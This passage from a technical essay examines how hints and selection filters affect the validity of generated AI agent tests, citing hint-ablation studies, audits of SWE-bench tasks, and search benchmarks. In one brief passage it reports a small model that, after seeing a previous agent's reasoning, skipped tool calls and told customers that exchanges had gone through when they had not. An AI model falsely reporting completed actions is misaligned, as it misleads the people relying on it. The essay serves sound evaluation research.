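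A question with this fault can still show low hint reliance. Suppose the solver finds the three companies in 60% of its attempts, with or without the hint. It then always picks Corrie if it has the hint, and otherwise picks one of the three at random. If the attempts are otherwise alike, the correct ones are three times as likely with the hint, so ρ is 1.1. This is the favourable case from above, with a guaranteed pass rate of 20%, which the solver reaches here by guessing. Even a success without the hint is therefore weak evidence that a question is sound. In three unhinted attempts at this faulty question, the solver has a 49% chance of passing at least once. The wrong answers from unhinted attempts are more informative than the pass rate, because the other two companies would each turn up about as often as Corrie.

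OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a real task with this kind of gap. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a description of a fault in open-source software and runs hidden tests on its repair. In this task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. The original programmer's repair passes, so the task is executable, but an agent that fixes the fault and picks another name fails. If a trial solver had seen part of the original repair as a hint, it would have learned the name, and the task would have looked sound.

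An agent's memory can have the same effect as a hint. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its researchers had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software had gained this parameter in about version 4.1. So even after every deliberate hint is removed, the solver may have more to go on than the question and the tools.

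A gap in a request is not a defect if the agent can find the missing information in its environment. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the related test SWE-Bench Pro, makes this distinction. The agents that investigated suspicious tasks could open the software and run its tests, which helped them tell whether nearby code settled an ambiguity or the missing requirement was impossible to infer. By the same standard, the vague request about suppliers would not be defective if the database contained a note defining a double payment as two unreturned payments for one invoice.

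The SWE-Bench Pro audit also gives evidence that agents can pass faulty tasks. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the 731 tasks to be broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient. For about another 25%, it was an overly strict test or a misleading or incomplete request. The best reported pass rate was 80.3%, which means that agent failed only about 20% of the tasks. Unless the reviewers were too severe, it must have passed some tasks that were unfair to it.

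A failure with a hint is also weak evidence about the task, because the hint itself may have confused the solver. Zou and colleagues gave models the full record of a successful run in the ordinary ALFWorld. In 52–97% of attempts, depending on the model and the hint, the model began with the last action in the record, such as putting a pepper shaker on the counter before it had picked one up. In a simulated shop, one small model was given a record that included the earlier agent's reasoning, and it made no tool calls in 33% of conversations. In most of those conversations, it quoted order numbers or prices from the hint, and in some it told the customer that an exchange had gone through when it had not. When the record left out the reasoning, the share of conversations without tool calls was only 0.7%.

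### Keeping the failures concentrates the broken questions

Test makers who want hard questions often discard those that solvers answer correctly. This filter keeps questions with wrong answer keys along with the hard ones, because a solver fails those too, however capable it is.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidate questions, and a filter keeps only those the solver fails on all three attempts. For 100 of the questions the answer key is wrong, and the solver never matches it. The other 900 are sound, and the solver gets each of them right 70% of the time. The solver has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% chance of failing a sound question three times, so the filter keeps about 24 of the 900, along with all 100 broken ones. Broken questions go from 10% of the set to about 80%.

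Suppose the question writers also check that a solver with a hint can succeed, and this removes half of the broken questions and no sound ones. About 50 broken and 24 sound questions remain, so 67% are still broken. The share stays high because the failure filter had already removed nearly all of the sound questions.

The hint determines whether such a check removes half of the broken questions. If the hint lists correct steps that lead to a different answer from the key, the solver will fail and expose the error. If the hint contains the wrong key, the solver can copy it and pass.

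For simplicity, the calculation assumes that solvers never match a wrong key, attempts are independent, the hinted check rejects no sound questions, and all sound questions are equally difficult. The last assumption is the least realistic. In the right-hand column of the table, the solver instead passes half of the sound questions 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, which keeps the average at 70%.

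| Questions kept | Broken questions left | Sound questions left, equal difficulty | Broken share, equal difficulty | Broken share, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| Failed one attempt of one | 100 | 270 | 27% | 27% |
| Failed two of two | 100 | 81 | 55% | 42% |
| Failed three of three | 100 | 24 | 80% | 57% |
| Failed three of three and passed the hinted check | 50 | 24 | 67% | 40% |

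When the sound questions vary in difficulty, more of them survive, and nearly all of those come from the harder half. The filter then does some of what its makers want, although more than half of the questions the solver fails three times are still broken. If a pipeline runs several solver checks in turn, the same calculation applies at each stage, starting from the share of broken questions left by the previous stage.

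Guo (2026) writes the same calculation as a formula in *Hard or Mislabeled?*: θ = π · c / f. θ is the share of survivors that are broken, π is the share of all candidates that are broken, c is the share of broken candidates that survive the filter, and f is the share of all candidates that survive it. In the example with equal difficulty, π is 0.10, c is 1 and f is 0.124, so θ is 0.80.

Guo also measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to test programs that recognise objects. Two separate groups of researchers had relabelled its 50,000 test images, so Guo could apply any filter and count the wrong labels among the images that remained. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The figure rose to 28% among the images that one standard program got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 programs in the main group got wrong. Only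 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the maker of a hard test would be looking for.

These figures also let us check one of the assumptions above. Only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived the strictest filter, which removed the rest because at least one program agreed with the wrong label. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survived, so wrong labels still came to dominate the remaining set. The filter raises the share of broken questions whenever it removes a larger fraction of the sound ones.

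The effect can be undone. ImageNet-A is a published collection of photographs that an image program had misclassified, narrowed by people to clear pictures of single objects. Guo had an annotator check a sample, and 10% of the labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. This is one person's judgement, and 60 of the 200 images were too unclear to decide. AdVQA, a test of questions about pictures, also consists of questions that fooled models, but annotators disagreed on only 10.5% of its answers, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary test of the same type. The likely reason is that people had removed invalid questions, though Guo offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

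The evidence is less complete for agent tasks. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, a high share given that human experts had already screened all 500 tasks in the test. But the audit did not cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so we can't tell from it how much higher the share is among failures. The share was higher still for text questions in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), where experts examined 152 cases from three public physics tests and attributed 148 to errors in the test or its grading and only four to the model.

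A reward for defeating the solver, like the one in Search Self-play, adds to the problem. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short programs and then predict their output, and rewarded it for writing programs it later got wrong. When they admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, the model's accuracy on separate problems rose from about 14% to 71%. Without this filter, the training material filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of how numbers are displayed, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. In a miniature language where every program has exactly one possible output, unfiltered training with the same rewards left accuracy close to where it started, so ambiguous programs seem to have caused the drop to 0.2%. These are training results, but the same reward would also encourage a test generator to write ambiguous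 questions.

### What three attempts can show

Even with perfect questions, a few attempts are a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose the solver's true pass rate on a question is 70%. The chance that it fails all three attempts is 2.7%, and the chance that it succeeds exactly once is 3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 18.9%. A rule that labels a question hard after at most one success in three attempts, as Wang and colleagues' does for attempts without a hint, would therefore mislabel this fairly easy question 21.6% of the time.

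| True pass rate | Chance of at most 1 success in 3 | Chance of at most 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | Below 0.1% |
| 70% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 30% | 78% | 65% |

Selection then makes the questions look harder than they are. If a pool contains 1,000 sound questions, all with a true pass rate of 70%, about 216 of them will be labeled "hard". The solver will have passed only 29% of the attempts used to label those questions, but it would pass 70% of new attempts at them. A test maker should therefore measure difficulty on new attempts, not on the ones used to select the questions.

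Letting a generator revise rejected questions makes this worse. If it can revise a question up to twice but only rewords it without really changing its difficulty, a question with a 70% pass rate has a 52% chance of counting as hard in at least one of the three rounds.

The effect of a hint on a single question is just as uncertain. Suppose hints are useless and the solver's pass rate on each question is 50% with or without them. If the solver makes three attempts at each question with a hint and three without, it will have more successes with the hint on about 34% of questions, and at least two more on about 11%. Averages over many questions are much steadier. With 300 questions and three attempts at each, the average pass rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A few attempts per question can therefore show whether hints help across a whole test, but not which questions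 they help with.

More attempts reduce this noise, but if test makers use them to demand more failures, they also concentrate the broken questions. In the example with mixed difficulty, keeping only questions with ten failures in ten attempts would leave about one sound question and 100 broken ones. Test makers can fix this by inspecting the remaining questions, and Guo's results suggest that the test can still be hard afterwards. Programs not used in the filtering identified 22% of the images that at least 50 of the 66 original programs got wrong. They identified 44% of the 444 images in that group that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object.

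## Experiments that give solvers a hint and take it away

Few researchers have tested tool-using agents with and without hints, so much of the evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and research tasks. The form of the hint and how the researchers chose their questions affect what the results can show about agent tests.

### Three attempts with a hint and three without

WildAWM, the pipeline by Wang and colleagues, comes closest to testing solvers on generated agent tasks with and without a hint. Its generator, a coding agent that runs on GLM-5.2, first invents a person, such as a freelance audio-visual technician, and fills a simulated computer day by day with that person's messages, orders and files. It then explores the computer and writes a task that an agent can complete only by using web pages, services such as messaging, and the command line. Along with the request, it writes a private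 rationale, a breakdown of the job into steps, a program that completes the task, and scripts that check the result. A separate model call turns the rationale into the hint.

The pipeline tests each task with agents from a pool of 18, which pairs three open models with six harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each task gets six attempts, three with a hint and three without. At least one attempt must succeed, and the successful agent must have used all three kinds of interface. If all three unhinted attempts succeed, the generator has to make the task harder. A task with two unhinted successes counts as medium, and a task with one or none counts as hard. The pipeline also checks the verifier. For instance, the verifier's scripts must fail on the untouched computer, and two model-based judges must agree with the scripts on all six attempts.

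One accepted task shows how little evidence these rules can require. In it, a technician is fitting out a display wall in a sports bar and needs surge protectors for the equipment rack. The agent has to combine an inventory, a parts list and a specification sheet, rank the possible products, put the best one in the cart of a simulated Amazon shop, write a restocking note and message a colleague. Two products have the same listed specifications, and the agent must choose the one with a white body and a digital display, which it can identify only from the photographs. One of the three hinted attempts succeeded and none of the unhinted ones did, so the task entered the collection as hard.

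One success in six attempts is weak evidence that the hint helped, because even if the hint made no difference, the success would fall among the hinted attempts half the time.

Like any success with a hint, it also doesn't show whether the task is discoverable. The request seems to contain what an agent needs, including a way to choose between the two products, but the hint may have supplied something the request lacked. Wang and colleagues print none of their hints. The pipeline's private notes name the correct surge protector, so a hint drawn from such notes could be anything from a reminder to look at the photographs to the product's name.

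Hinted attempts are more useful for finding broken environments. The generator keeps notes on its past mistakes, including a reminder to first check whether the website really saves changes if every attempt fails even with the hint. In a recurring fault, a page reported success without adding anything to the database, which made the task impossible. Without the hint, those failures would have looked much like failures on a hard task.

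### How much of the gap comes from selection

Across the 341 accepted tasks, agents succeeded in 45.6% of hinted attempts and 21.3% of unhinted ones. The acceptance rules explain part of this 24-point gap, because they excluded tasks with three unhinted successes but allowed tasks with three hinted successes. If hints were useless and every candidate task had a true pass rate of 70%, the accepted tasks would still show a pass rate of about 70% with hints and only 54% without.

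The published totals can be used to work out how many tasks needed the hint to be accepted. If the averages cover the final six attempts at each task, 21.3% corresponds to 218 successes in 1,023 unhinted attempts. The 68 medium tasks account for 136 of these successes, leaving 82 for the 273 hard tasks, each of which can have at most one.

| Unhinted successes out of three | Accepted tasks | Label |
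|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | Hard |
| One | 82 | Hard |
| Two | 68 | Medium |
| Three | 0 | Sent back |

So 56% of the tasks entered the collection on hinted successes alone.

The same counts show that selection can't explain the whole gap. Suppose hints did nothing and the pipeline assigned agents to the two groups at random. A task with one success would be equally likely to have it with or without the hint, and a task with several successes would be more likely to have exactly one unhinted success than none. Tasks with no unhinted success would then be no more common than tasks with exactly one, but they are more than twice as common. The hints did help, but measuring how much would require new attempts at the accepted tasks.

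### More agents and fewer checks

Wang and colleagues also tried the tasks on 24 agents, the original 18 plus six that use Claude Opus 4.8. Without hints, the 24 agents between them solved every task, and the original 18 solved over 95%. With hints, those 18 between them solved every task. The results without hints are much better evidence of discoverability than the acceptance rule provides. A hint improves an agent's chances on a given attempt, but with enough attempts, agents can solve nearly all of the tasks without one.

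The sample behind this result may be small, however. According to the same analysis, 51.5% of the tasks were solved by all three open models when they had hints. No whole number of tasks out of 341 gives that percentage, but 17 out of 33 does, and Wang and colleagues set aside 33 tasks for testing. Many attempts also give a lenient verifier more chances to make a mistake. The scripts agreed with the majority of the model judges on 95 of 100 sampled attempts. If the scripts wrongly passed 2% of failed attempts, there would be a 38% chance of at least one false success in 24 failed attempts.

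The tasks that the strongest model never solved may be a good place to look for faults in the test. GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of the 33 test tasks on a single attempt, but failed nine of them (27.3%) on all eight attempts. If the 24 agents faced the same 33 tasks, each of those nine was solved by at least one weaker agent. The weaker agents may have had a useful habit that GPT-6 Astra lacks, or they may have been lucky with a vague request or a strict verifier. Reading the records of the nine tasks would probably show which.

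In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rebuilt their training data five times, each time without one of the checks, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version. With all the checks, training raised the model's average score on four tests from 22.3% to 31.9%. Without the difficulty rule, the average was 26.4%. Leaving out the solvability rule lowered the average least, to 29.3%, and the score on one web browsing test was higher without it.

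This result doesn't show that solvability hardly matters, because the researchers' main training recipe kept only successful attempts, so a task that nobody could solve would have dropped out anyway. A test doesn't filter out unsolvable tasks in this way. In addition, one of the four tests was the pipeline's own set of 33 tasks, all of which had passed every check, so it may favour a model trained on similar tasks.

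### Taking people's hints away

Human-written puzzles allow a comparison that avoids WildAWM's selection problem. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems. The person who posts a puzzle already knows the answer and sometimes adds hints. About a fifth of the puzzles have at least one.

Sharma and colleagues ran two models without tools on the same 255 puzzles, with and without these hints. Forty of the puzzles had hints, and nobody had chosen those 40 based on how models did with or without the hints. When the hints were removed from these puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 44.7%, a net loss of four puzzles out of 38 (two results were missing). Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 35.0%, a net loss of six out of 40. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with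 two or more hints.

The other 215 puzzles serve as a control because they have no hints to remove. The models received identical text in both runs, so any change in the results is noise. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right, so about one result in ten differed between the runs.

The figure of 1.4 points makes the hint effect look more certain than it is, because random changes cancel out better over 215 puzzles than over 40. If one result in ten changes at random, the score on 40 puzzles will typically move by about two puzzles, or five percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss is twice that and Claude Opus 5.5's is three times. The hints very probably helped, especially as both models did worse without them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and may be more so if results on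 these harder puzzles vary more from run to run.

The hinted puzzles are clearly harder. Even with the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved only 55% of them, compared with 79% of the others. People probably add hints to puzzles that others are struggling with, so comparing the two groups without removing any hints could make it seem that hints make puzzles harder to solve.

It's also unclear how the hints help. Some may save the solver a difficult step, while others may rule out answers that fit the puzzle as well as the intended one. One of the researchers, who knows the website well, estimates that about 5% of its puzzles have more than one valid answer. As with the ambiguous request about suppliers, someone would have to read the wrong answers to tell which kind of help a hint gave.

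### When the reference solution makes an agent worse

A more informative hint doesn't always help more. InnovatorBench, a test by Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), has 20 research tasks on language models, such as filtering training data or designing a reward for training. Each task comes from a published paper and is scored on a scale that puts a simple baseline near 0 and the paper's solution near 80. The hint describes the paper's solution, and Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed it would get about 80% of the score.

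Claude Sonnet 4 ran once under the normal conditions and once with an instruction to open the hint right after reading the task. The table gives the final scores.

| Type of task | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing data | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Filtering data | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Augmenting data | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Designing a loss function | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Designing a reward | 11.6 | 15.1 |
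| Building an agent's supporting software | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Average over all tasks | 24.0 | 13.9 |

A loss function measures a model's errors during training. Wu and colleagues argue that the hard part of designing loss functions and rewards is finding a good method, and that the hint removes this difficulty. In the data tasks, the agent can already earn a fair score with a simple method of its own. With the hint, it tried to reproduce a more elaborate method and made coding mistakes. This explanation is plausible, and it would also fit the fall in the last type of task, which they do not discuss.

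The individual figures are less reliable than they look in the table. The 20 tasks are spread over six types, so each type has only three or four on average, and one failed run can change its score a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model now, and a model that is better at programming might have reproduced the published solutions without trouble.

Still, the result matters for any pipeline that uses hinted attempts to check whether a task has a solution. Every task here had a solution and the agent was given it, yet the agent scored only 13.9 on average. A pipeline that rejected tasks on which a hinted solver did badly would have thrown out many of these. Zou and colleagues found a similar problem when models began their own runs by copying the last action of a recorded run. A short description of the goal or of an obstacle may therefore be a better hint for a trial solver than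 a complete method, although nobody has compared the two on the same agent tasks.

### Hints in stages

Test makers can also use hints to adjust difficulty. If a test is so hard that every model scores close to zero, its results can't show which model is better, but an easier version might. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) used reference solutions to make easier versions. They had a model split each solution into three separate hints, told it not to reveal the final answer, and gave the tested models none, one, two or all three.

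One set of questions was made up of competition mathematics problems that two versions of Gemini 1.5 had solved less than 10% of the time. With all three hints, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 80%. The models differed most clearly with one or two hints, because the problems were too hard without any and too easy with all three.

The hints also changed which model came out ahead. Without hints, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But it gained less from each hint, and in the end even the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it by more than 30 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is relatively good at hard problems and the Gemini models at easier ones. Part of the pattern may arise because they chose mathematics problems that the Gemini models had failed, which lowers Gemini's unhinted scores but not GPT-4o's.

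Another experiment, with 148 olympiad-level problems that they had not filtered this way, supports only part of the conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's solutions with its own and picked the better one. The table shows how often it preferred the model's solution to its own, for four of the eight models.

| Model | No hint | Three hints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.4% | 48.0% |
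| GPT-4-1106 | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 26.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 31.1% | 39.2% |

This time GPT-4o started behind Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it again benefited less from hints. GPT-4-1106 fell from second to seventh among the eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the judge and the opponent, and Zhou and colleagues also found that model judges tend to prefer their own answers. Even so, the shifts are large enough to suggest that using a hint well is partly a separate skill. If so, a ranking on hinted questions reflects both that skill and the one the original test measures.

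### Revealing a solution bit by bit

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, turned the amount of help into a continuous quantity, the hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. They used three methods:

- In truncation, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.4, for example, it sees the first 40%.
- In masking, it sees the whole solution with some of the words blanked out at random. At H = 0.4, 60% of the words are missing.
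- In logit mixing, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. The higher H is, the more its preferences count.

For the first two methods, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions, then searched the rewritten solutions for it and read the matches. Four of the 600 solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still stated the answer, as did two of the 1,760 solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

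Accuracy rose smoothly as H increased, even for models that scored close to zero on the original test. Larger models mostly stayed ahead of smaller ones at every level. One formula described both effects fairly well:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here C is the size of the model on a logarithmic scale, measured by its number of parameters or its training computation. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is the accuracy floor for the weakest models, A is the highest accuracy possible, and L sets the lower end of the curve. The researchers estimate these three numbers and the β values from the data. Because the formula adds the effects of C and H before applying the curve, a hint can substitute for a larger model. Raising H by one unit has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁ units.

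This makes it possible to predict a large model's score on a hard test from small models that can answer almost none of it. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to the small models at all hint levels, then set H to 0 for the large one. Over several model families and tests, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard method that uses only unhinted scores. In one extreme case, the standard method used two small models to predict that a larger one would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

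### How far the order of the models survives

A good forecast for a model family doesn't guarantee that hints will rank very similar models correctly. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues took seven weak models whose unhinted scores on AIME ranged from 0.06% to 0.81%, and another seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. They established the true order with 4,096 unhinted attempts per problem on AIME and 1,024 on Humanity's Last Exam, then checked how well a ranking from only a few attempts matched it.

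Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. With one attempt per problem, giving the model a partial solution raised τ by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam. Seven models form 21 pairs, so each gain amounts to about three more pairs in the right order. Without hints, matching these results took about five or six attempts per problem.

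The best amount of help differed between the tests. On AIME, agreement was highest when the models saw 70% of the solution and dropped sharply when they saw all of it. A model with the whole solution only has to supply the last step, which probably requires a different skill from solving the problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, agreement kept improving up to the full solution. A test maker therefore can't choose a hint level on one test and assume it will work on another. The researchers avoided choosing a single level by mixing levels across problems.

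For models this weak, even the true order is open to dispute. On Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers also ranked the models by the share of problems they solved at least once in k attempts. With k = 5, this ranking agreed fairly well with the one by average accuracy (τ = 0.62). With k = 50, the two barely agreed (τ = 0.05), so a ranking made with hints can't match both the k = 50 ranking and the one by average accuracy.

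A given hint level may also help some models more than others. With logit mixing, small models in the Qwen2.5 family did better than larger ones at intermediate levels. The larger models favoured their own tokens more strongly, so the helper changed their choices less often. At H = 1, when the two models disagreed about the next token, the mixture favoured the helper's choice 51% of the time for the smallest model and 37% for a larger one. With truncation, weak models can instead be the ones that benefit less. Some scored at most 12% on primary-school arithmetic problems even after reading the entire solution except its final answer, because they couldn't use it.

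### From worked solutions to agents' runs

All of these tests ask for a single written answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that an agent could get a similar hint by starting from part of a successful run. The simulated environment would replay the first steps, and the agent would continue from there. This could save a lot of money on expensive tests. They estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack used by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000.

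The smooth curves may not carry over. In the furniture maker's accounts, a careful agent lists the March payments and then opens six of them. If a recorded run opened the two payments to Corrie Brassware first, the first three of its seven calls would reveal the answer. If it opened them last, even the first five calls would leave the agent with real work to do. The value of the hint therefore depends on where the decisive record appears in the run, as well as on how much of the run the agent sees. The resulting jumps in difficulty might average out over many tasks, but they would make the hint level a poor guide to how hard any one task is.

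Removing the final answer would not prevent this, because tool results earlier in the run may contain that answer. A replay also does part of the agent's task. It may already have created files or placed orders, and it shows the agent where to look.

Some early evidence suggests that partial runs can at least rank models. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) used successful runs by trained agents to assess ten base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into useful agents. Many base models can't reliably write a valid tool call, so they fail ordinary agent tests whatever their potential. All three of the paper's methods produced rankings that agreed closely with how well the trained version of each model did on SWE-bench Verified.

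This is encouraging because the runs involve many steps in changing software. But ten models is a small sample, and they would be easy to rank if they differed widely in ability. SWE-bench Verified is also an imperfect standard, since OpenAI found serious faults in more than half of the tasks it audited. Even if a method ranks models in the same order as that test, this is little evidence that any particular task is sound.

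In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents hints partway through a task. Their test has 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools, which may time out, rename a field or contradict each other. Each task still has at least one route to the right answer, such as trying again or checking a second source, and people reviewed the tasks to confirm this. The best of twelve models solved only 51%. When agents ran into difficulty, hints about how to recover helped them solve many of the tasks they had otherwise failed. Extra rounds of reasoning without such hints helped less.

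The comparison with extra reasoning is useful because any second chance will turn some failures into successes. It suggests that the agents often lacked the right diagnosis, not just time. Tian and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from the agents rather than from impossible tasks. The human review supports this conclusion more directly than the hinted successes do.

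## How hidden information gets into the question

In the experiments so far, researchers chose each hint and knew what was in it. A generator can also accidentally reveal hidden information. It may include part of the solution in the wording of a request, or repeat a pattern across many requests that makes their answers predictable.

### Answers, identifiers, methods and patterns

The sound request about the furniture maker's invented accounts is "Which supplier did we pay twice for the same invoice in March, without getting the money back?" An agent needs seven tool calls to answer it. Each request below includes some of the generator's hidden information.

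| Request | What the agent learns | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Which supplier did we pay twice in March? I need to ask Corrie for the refund." | The answer | None |
| "Which supplier did we overpay with payment 7388?" | A record number | Find that number in the March list |
| "Which supplier did we pay twice for the brass hinges?" | A clue that fits one supplier | Search for the product |
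| "List the March payments, open any equal pairs, and name the supplier with one invoice and no refund." | The method | All seven calls |

The last request doesn't reduce the number of calls the agent has to make. It is a fair question for testing whether an agent can operate the tools, but it gives away too much if the test is supposed to measure planning.

Patterns across questions are harder to spot because each question can be sound on its own. Suppose a generator writes 100 questions about double payments and always adds the real double payment to the database last, so that pair has the highest payment numbers. An agent that expects this can open one pair of payments instead of three. Yes-or-no questions are especially prone to such patterns. If a program searches a company's records for missing documents and asks whether each one exists, the answer will always be no. An agent that keeps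 no memory between questions can't learn the pattern during the test, but it may have learned it from training questions written by the same generator.

Rewording a request does not rule out every shortcut. *REALHOP* (2026), a study of questions that combine facts from several sources, notes that a model may also recall the answer from memory or find a shorter path than the question writer planned.

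### One question in three forms

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Demystifying Deep Search* that many tests of web search include hints in the wording of their questions. A path hint spells out the chain of reasoning, and a specification hint describes the answer through constraints that only one person or thing satisfies. They illustrate both with the family of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer.

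| Form | Question | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Path hint | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | Look up three relations in the order given |
| Specification hint | Which former footballer presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Find the person who fits every clue |
| No hint | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Work out which connections lead to the answer |

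The answer each time is Graham Cornes. Song and colleagues cite HotpotQA, an older test of reading and reasoning, as an example of path hints, and BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, as an example of specification hints. Their own test, WebDetective, uses only the third form.

The question without a hint would be the easiest of the three in ordinary Wikipedia. WebDetective starts from simple questions whose answer is one link away from the subject's page. A program then removes that link and looks for the shortest remaining chain of links. For Kane Cornes, the chain runs to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham.

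Agents work in a copy of Wikipedia that hides each name on the chain until the agent opens the page before it. An agent can't find Chad until it visits Kane's page, or Nicole until it visits Chad's. Without this masking, a search might turn up a page that mentions Kane and Graham together, and the agent could skip the chain.

After automatic checks, including one that removes each piece of evidence in turn, two researchers reviewed about 450 questions and accepted 200. An earlier version of the paper, *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), lists subtle hints in the wording among the common reasons for rejection. Some questions mentioned an attribute that gave away a person or thing in the middle of the chain. The human review took 20 hours, but it was worthwhile because it caught questions that the automatic checks had missed.

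The masking does not block every other path to the answer. One question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The planned chain goes through a single that included the song, but an agent can also find the album through the discography of the band, Belle and Sebastian. Song and colleagues accept such alternative paths as valid reasoning.

Masking also can't hide facts that a model has memorized. The researchers dropped questions that Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, but other models may have memorized more or different facts. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models they tested, answered 48 of the 200 questions correctly. By their measure, it had the full chain of evidence for only 32, so it must have got at least 16 right in some other way, perhaps by recalling the answer or guessing.

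### What the score of 56% leaves open

Song and colleagues tested 25 models, allowing each up to 40 tool calls per question and 32,000 tokens of text. OpenAI's o3-Pro did best, answering 56.0% of questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok-4 both scored 50.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 44.5%, and the weakest model scored 12.5%. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain.

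The researchers conclude that current systems "excel at executing given reasoning paths but fail when required to discover them". To show this, they would need a hint ablation that adds the reasoning path to the questions' wording, but neither version of the paper reports one. High scores on HotpotQA can't replace this ablation, because that test has different questions and no masked pages.

The low scores therefore can't be attributed to the missing hints, but several other causes are plausible. One is the masking itself, since an agent that searches for a person and finds nothing may reasonably decide that Wikipedia has no such page. The 2025 version describes models that gave up after a few failed searches, and some that learned of Chad but refused to open his page. They could not tell a hidden page from one they had not yet looked for. Some models also stopped putting their answers in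 the required format as the text of earlier searches accumulated.

Combining the evidence was another difficulty. GPT-5 had all the necessary facts for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. The 79% figure is generous because it includes facts that the model never looked up but could supply when asked about them directly. Still, the gap suggests that many failures came after the search. A path hint might help at that stage too, since it tells the solver how the facts fit together.

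In the Kane Cornes example, the facts don't quite settle the question. If Kane and Chad were half-brothers with the same mother, the husband of Chad's stepmother would not be Kane's father. This is easy to overlook if you already know the answer, and the reviewers had both the answer and the chain in front of them. The version with the path hint avoids the problem because it asks for the husband. If models did better on that version, part of the improvement could come from the clearer question.

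A fair comparison would take relatively little work, because WebDetective stores the chain for every question and a program or model could turn it into a path hint. Each tested model would answer both wordings in the masked Wikipedia and in the ordinary one. The four scores would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the masking.

The researchers built their own search workflow, EvidenceLoop, which scored 25.0% in the main comparison but between 49% and 56% in a later experiment on how much searching it did. They may have used a stronger underlying model the second time, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

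All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. In slides for a 2026 conference, Song and Liu still gave 56.0% as the best result, and no score for a newer model seems to be available. The best models of late 2026 can handle much longer tasks, so they would probably score higher.

### When a clue belongs in the question

Clues can be acceptable in a question if they leave the solver plenty to do. BrowseComp's question writers worked backwards from short answers, as *MedBrowseComp* (2025) explains, so they had the privileged hint, while the solver gets only the clues. *FALCA* (2026), which tests a search agent on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, describes how solvers have to keep rephrasing their searches, combine evidence from several pages and eliminate candidates that fit only some of the clues. People also search from clues, for instance when they remember a film's plot but not its title.

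Many questions also need clues to have a single right answer. "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" needs none because a person has only one biological father. But the request about the double payment would be ambiguous without the words "for the same invoice", which exclude Dunmore Haulage, and "without getting the money back", which exclude Ostler Timber. These words are part of a specification hint by Song and colleagues' definition. A test that banned all such clues would be limited to relations that have only one answer.

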